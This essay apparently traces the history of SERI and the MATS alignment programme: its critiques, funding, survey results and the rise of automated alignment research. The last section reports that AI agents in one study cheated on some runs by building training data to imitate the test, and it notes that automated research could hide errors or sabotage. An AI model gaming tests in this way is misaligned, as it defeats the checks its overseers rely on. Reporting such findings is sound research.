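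*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that only three alumni who had finished the programme before winter 2023–24 described themselves as working on capabilities. That figure doesn't resolve how to count safety researchers at the companies that build the most powerful models. In the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, one person asked whether training staff for those companies was the most useful thing MATS could do. The reply was that scholars seemed strongly motivated to reduce the risks from AI, which is reassuring but doesn't show what effect their work has.

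The remaining criticism was that scholars would defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined. Kidd wrote that MATS told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor saw the problem without simply adopting that view. A month into the in-person stage, each scholar had to submit a plan explaining what danger the project addressed and how the work would help. MATS tried to house scholars with people from other mentors' groups, and several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged.

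These measures are sensible, but the programme's design also encouraged deference. Mentors chose scholars by their answers to the mentors' own questions, and the scholars then usually began by working on the mentors' agendas. The scholars also lived and worked among other alignment researchers in Berkeley. Many people in the field had told Lightcone's staff that they found it hard to think clearly in that social environment and did better after getting some distance from it.

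Lightcone complained that MATS in particular had invested in too many people before knowing them well. One staff member would have preferred to invite applicants to a workshop of about four days, get to know them, and then support a smaller number of the best. The organisers had similarly said they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant, so the two sides mostly disagreed about whether written questions and a short trial were enough to identify strong applicants.

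### What the scholars should learn

After the winter cohort, an engineer published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, arguing that the curriculum was too narrow. The engineer agreed with MATS that the field was pre-paradigmatic and concluded that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, including how to judge a theory and choose a method. The engineer argued that MATS should teach this directly, because its scholars had only months to learn what university students pick up from their supervisors over several years. The engineer found only two related seminars on the last cohort's list, a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

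MATS replied that it had run several workshops on research strategy that winter, and that staff who played no part in evaluating scholars had regularly helped them with it individually. It planned to do more in the summer and was reviewing the whole curriculum. It was open to a seminar on ethical naturalism, the view that moral facts are facts about the natural world, but thought the subject too remote from most scholars' projects to teach regularly. The engineer accepted that MATS already seemed to be doing most of what the letter had asked for, though "this was not visible from the outside". Another commenter pointed out that MATS also prepared people for jobs at organisations such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the engineer conceded that a junior member of a team with a clear agenda needs this training much less.

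MATS and the engineer disagreed about how many approaches the field should pursue. MATS wanted a diverse portfolio, so that some of its research would be useful however AI developed. The engineer thought that with limited people and time, the best number of conceptual approaches to alignment was probably five to seven, or even fewer, and that most effort should go into developing existing ones. Adding agendas protects against a shared mistake only if each gets enough good researchers to find out whether it works. The winter cohort had 58 scholars, most of them new to the field, and 17 mentors, or about 3.4 scholars per mentor.

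## Many risks or AI first: how SERI's work divided, 2022–2026

In April 2022 SERI advertised two programmes in Berkeley for the same summer. One was the second round of MATS, which took only people who wanted to work on AI alignment. The other, announced on 1 April, was the third year of SERI's summer research fellowship, which offered ten paid weeks for projects on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk or climate change, with some room for field-building and miscellaneous topics (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2022).

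The fellowship is good evidence that SERI had not simply turned to AI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022) records $400,000 for it, compared with $210,000 for stipends the year before. But the announcement only shows which subjects SERI was willing to support. If most of the fellows chose AI, the program was mostly an AI fellowship in practice, even though it was open to all four risks.

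Jeyapragasan described SERI in the same broad terms to 80,000 Hours a few weeks before the fellowship began. Asked what programmes SERI ran, Jeyapragasan listed the fellowship, the online conference, the professors' course, a round of hiring for postdoctoral researchers and some help with Cambridge's AI safety course, but not MATS. The omission may have been an oversight, but MATS already had its own organisers and grants, so by mid-2022 SERI looked more like two programmes sharing a name than one organisation choosing between risks.

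### Where the money went

The turn to AI looks much sharper in Open Philanthropy's grants. Much of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles money and logistics for university research groups. The other recipients were SERI, AI Safety Support (a charity for people entering the field), and Conjecture (an AI company in London).

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Source |
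|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | $1,500,000 | SERI | General work over two years | Good Ventures |
| May 2021 | $210,000 | BERI | Summer fellowship stipends | Good Ventures |
| June 2022 | $400,000 | BERI | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | $630,000 | SERI | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | First MATS cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second MATS cohort | Open Philanthropy |
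| October 2022 | $457,380 | Conjecture | MATS in London | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third MATS cohort | Good Ventures |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third MATS cohort | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | Conjecture | MATS | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | BERI | Fourth MATS cohort | Good Ventures |
| Undated | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth MATS cohort | Open Philanthropy |

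A few of the dates are uncertain. Open Philanthropy's 2022 notice dates the stipend grant to March 2021 rather than May, and the dates of the first two MATS grants come from the notices for later grants.

In 2021 SERI's general work received $1.71 million and MATS received $195,000. In 2022 MATS received about $5.05 million. That is more than four times what the general work received that year, even counting half of the two-year general grant toward 2022. If the undated $630,000 was also for 2022, it is nearly three times as much.

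None of the MATS money went to SERI, though. Open Philanthropy lists only two grants to SERI, the $1.5 million and the $630,000. The professors did not have to give up work on nuclear war or climate change to pay for MATS.

MATS also cost far more per person. The April 2022 grant comes to about $32,500 for each of the 31 scholars in the second cohort, who needed housing and offices in Berkeley. The 2021 stipend grant comes to $3,000 for each of that summer's roughly 70 interns, who worked from home. SERI may have had other money for the interns. The shift toward MATS was therefore much smaller in people than in dollars.

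The totals also reflect the funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy made most of the MATS grants from its programme on risks from advanced AI. A funder with a separate AI budget can fund a promising AI programme without asking whether one on nuclear risk would be better. The grants show that the funder was eager to support alignment training, but they are weak evidence that SERI's leaders had decided the other risks mattered less.

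### The case for covering many risks

Part of the argument for breadth has to be reconstructed. In its simplest version, if nobody can say with confidence whether AI or an engineered pandemic is the greater danger, it seems unwise to train people for only one of them. MATS's organisers had reasoned the same way about research agendas within alignment. A reader of Jeyapragasan's later writing made the point about AI as a whole, objecting to "putting all our eggs in one highly speculative basket" when the case for AI safety might look overblown in ten years.

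SERI was only a small part of the world's effort. Many thousands of people already worked on climate change and arms control, but very few worked on alignment. A small group can therefore make the overall effort more balanced by specialising in alignment, even though its own work becomes narrower.

Students' interests are another reason for breadth, though this too is a reconstruction. Climate change was the most popular topic among SERI's first applicants. A student who cares about nuclear weapons and reads Russian may have a lot to offer arms control but very little to offer alignment research, so a programme that covers only AI will probably lose that student.

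SERI's people at Stanford published one argument of their own, that the risks interact. Their 2023 conference was about these interactions, and SERI's *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* collects 21 pieces from it. One considers how a nuclear winter would compound the damage humanity had already done by exceeding environmental limits. Edwards wrote about whether climate change is ungovernable. Trond Undheim contributed a chapter on SERI's Cascading Risk Study and ended the volume by describing a new "paradigm" of cascading existential risks. SERI also produced scenarios of extinction in 2075.

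A made-up example shows why interactions between risks could matter. Suppose civilisation could survive either a nuclear war or a severe pandemic but not both, and that each has a 10% chance of happening this century. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a war would raise the chance of a pandemic to 50%, by wrecking hospitals and laboratories, the chance of both is 5%. Specialists who each study one of the two could estimate its 10% chance correctly and still miss most of the danger that both will happen.

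This is a good reason for some people to study several risks together, but less clearly a reason to train most students that way, since someone has to know enough about pandemics to estimate the 50%. Scenarios for 2075 are also very hard to check.

Only two of the 21 pieces have AI in their titles, one on the psychological effects of highly disruptive AI and the other on fairness. MATS ran its fourth cohort that year, so the two sides of SERI had quite different ideas of what their subject was.

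### The case for AI first

Jeyapragasan gave the fullest argument for putting AI first, but only after leaving SERI. In the 2022 interview, Jeyapragasan had already said that more people should build up particular fields, with courses, mentors and career advice for each, and that organisers should start with the problem, find what was holding up progress and design programmes to fix that. This argument favours training by subject, and would have supported a biosecurity version of MATS as well as one on AI.

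A year later, *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (Jeyapragasan, 2023) compared AI safety groups with effective altruism groups (CB stands for community building). Jeyapragasan had spent a year helping to run AI safety groups at MIT and elsewhere around Boston. At MIT, AI safety programmes had drawn about five times as many applications as effective altruism ones, with similar amounts of advertising. About two dozen people who had excelled in international competitions or had significant research experience took part in the AI safety programmes, and very few of them took part in the effective altruism ones. Jeyapragasan believed the pattern was similar but weaker at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

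Jeyapragasan explained that people with technical skills want to work on a technical subject. Organisers of an AI group also have to learn the subject, so they can move into research later, and professors and graduate students find more to talk about. Many people already working full-time on AI risk were not mainly motivated by altruism towards future generations, so a group that began with moral philosophy might needlessly put off useful people.

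The timing makes the figures hard to interpret. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed and badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. An AI group would probably have done well compared with an effective altruism group that year, regardless of the quality of its programmes. Jeyapragasan mentioned both developments, and thought the FTX scandal had affected students less than expected. The figures are also weak evidence about a group like SERI, which focused on several risks rather than effective altruism in general, although Jeyapragasan added that professors and graduate students had engaged more with AI groups than with existential risk groups.

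Jeyapragasan started from the assumption that reducing existential risk from AI was probably the most effective way to do good. The usual argument from urgency can be added to this. If very powerful AI might arrive within a decade or two, a researcher trained in 2022 could help to shape it, but one trained in 2040 might be too late. The danger of nuclear war, by contrast, is likely to last as long as the weapons do. MATS's organisers had already pointed to the shortage of researchers.

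Jeyapragasan had doubts too. AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know whether the interest would last, and the subject was becoming much less neglected, which weakened one of the main reasons for choosing it. Like MATS's critics, Jeyapragasan also worried that building up the field had sped up AI development, and several readers responded to this point. One had heard people in MATS joke that they would have to work on AI capabilities if they couldn't get safety jobs, and others knew graduates who had applied for both kinds of job.

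In a companion piece, *Why EA Community Building*, Jessica McCurdy of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that general organising was still the right choice for a significant number of people. She hoped the two kinds of group would share data and lessons. Jeyapragasan largely agreed, and wanted to move extra resources towards AI rather than close the other groups.

### SERI at Stanford since 2023

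At Stanford, SERI kept covering all four risks but stopped recruiting widely. Its 2021 internship had been open to applicants worldwide. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship* (2025) was open only to Stanford students, as was the 2026 round, for which CISAC offered $8,000 for ten weeks on campus. Fellows met weekly with scholars of AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate policy, and finished with a poster and a presentation. This program was close to what Luby and Edwards wanted in 2020.

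SERI also continued its conferences, now as one-day symposia. The 2025 symposium focused on risks that arise where global problems and the policies meant to solve them intersect (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2025). Admission was free for the first 180 people, and anyone else could watch online, according to *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI)* (2025).

The next symposium, on 3 April 2026, was about emerging technologies, and in-person registration filled up, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026). The agenda from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2026) lists 315 minutes of talks and panels, excluding the opening and closing. Two sessions were explicitly about AI, one on geopolitics and one on its effects on society, and they took up 90 minutes. With the opening talk by the AI researcher Stuart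 Russell, the total was 120 minutes, or 38%. Defence against biological threats had 75 minutes, weapons of mass destruction 45, and energy and the environment 30. AI had the largest share, but most of the time went to other topics, and the two AI panels featured political scientists and security experts rather than alignment researchers.

### MATS on its own

Open Philanthropy still described MATS as SERI's in June 2023. By November, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) no longer mentioned SERI, and the program's name had gained an ampersand, becoming "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". The separation therefore seems to have happened in the second half of 2023, at least formally. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3.4 million for MATS as a separate organisation.

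The best-documented figures on its results come from a survey in the first half of 2024. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 people replied, 46% of those who had taken part in the first four programmes. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78% is impressive, but more than half of the alumni did not reply. The true share would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing such work, and about 90% if all of them were.

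Independent research is also less secure than a job. One respondent had applied for safety positions "for years" and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

MATS also asked about counterfactual impact. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong, and 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a low bar. The organisers believed in mentoring, and 72% of respondents rated their mentors as a major source of value, but more (82%) said the same of their fellow scholars. About money, 30% of respondents would have come without a stipend, so it had not been the barrier for them.

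Later figures are higher or about the same, but less detailed. When it advertised its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active, but it did not explain how it had counted. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, about a quarter of the roughly 450 people it had trained. According to an unsigned analysis of the results, successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the figures are best read as an upper bound. They may be unreliable even as an upper bound. The analysis places 94% of respondents from the most recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so the categories must overlap a great deal or contain errors.

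In that survey, alumni most often said MATS had helped by improving their skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). New skills add something to the field, but a stronger résumé may only decide which of two good applicants gets a job, unless it helps an employer find someone clearly better or fill a post that would have stayed empty.

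Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is a stronger case, because a new organisation creates jobs. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in MATS and later became a mentor. MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn is well placed to know, but the quotation comes from an advertisement for MATS, and Hobbhahn might have done other valuable safety work instead. SERI also deserves credit only if Hubinger and Open Philanthropy would not have set up something similar with another partner.

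MATS has meanwhile begun to broaden, adding a biosecurity track for autumn 2026 and another for people who want to found organisations or build up the field (MATS, 2026). Three years after leaving SERI, it was again recruiting for biosecurity, one of SERI's original risks besides AI.

### Whether researchers are still scarce

MATS is based on the idea that the world has too few trained alignment researchers. AI systems can now do part of that job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen.

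The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the ability to make so many attempts is much of the agents' advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the hardware for training the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

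It is therefore hard to argue that the field lacks people to devise and test fixes for faults that people already know how to measure. A new MATS scholar might once have taken on that kind of project. Humans still chose the faults and the tests, and the researchers had to exclude 2.4% of the runs because the agents cheated, for example by building training data to imitate the test.

Much of alignment has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if the AI is not attempting sabotage. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 about hiring in the field said automation was raising the standard for human contributions. That leaves a shortage of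 people who can decide what to measure and tell when a result is wrong. MATS has mostly relied on its mentors for this kind of judgement.
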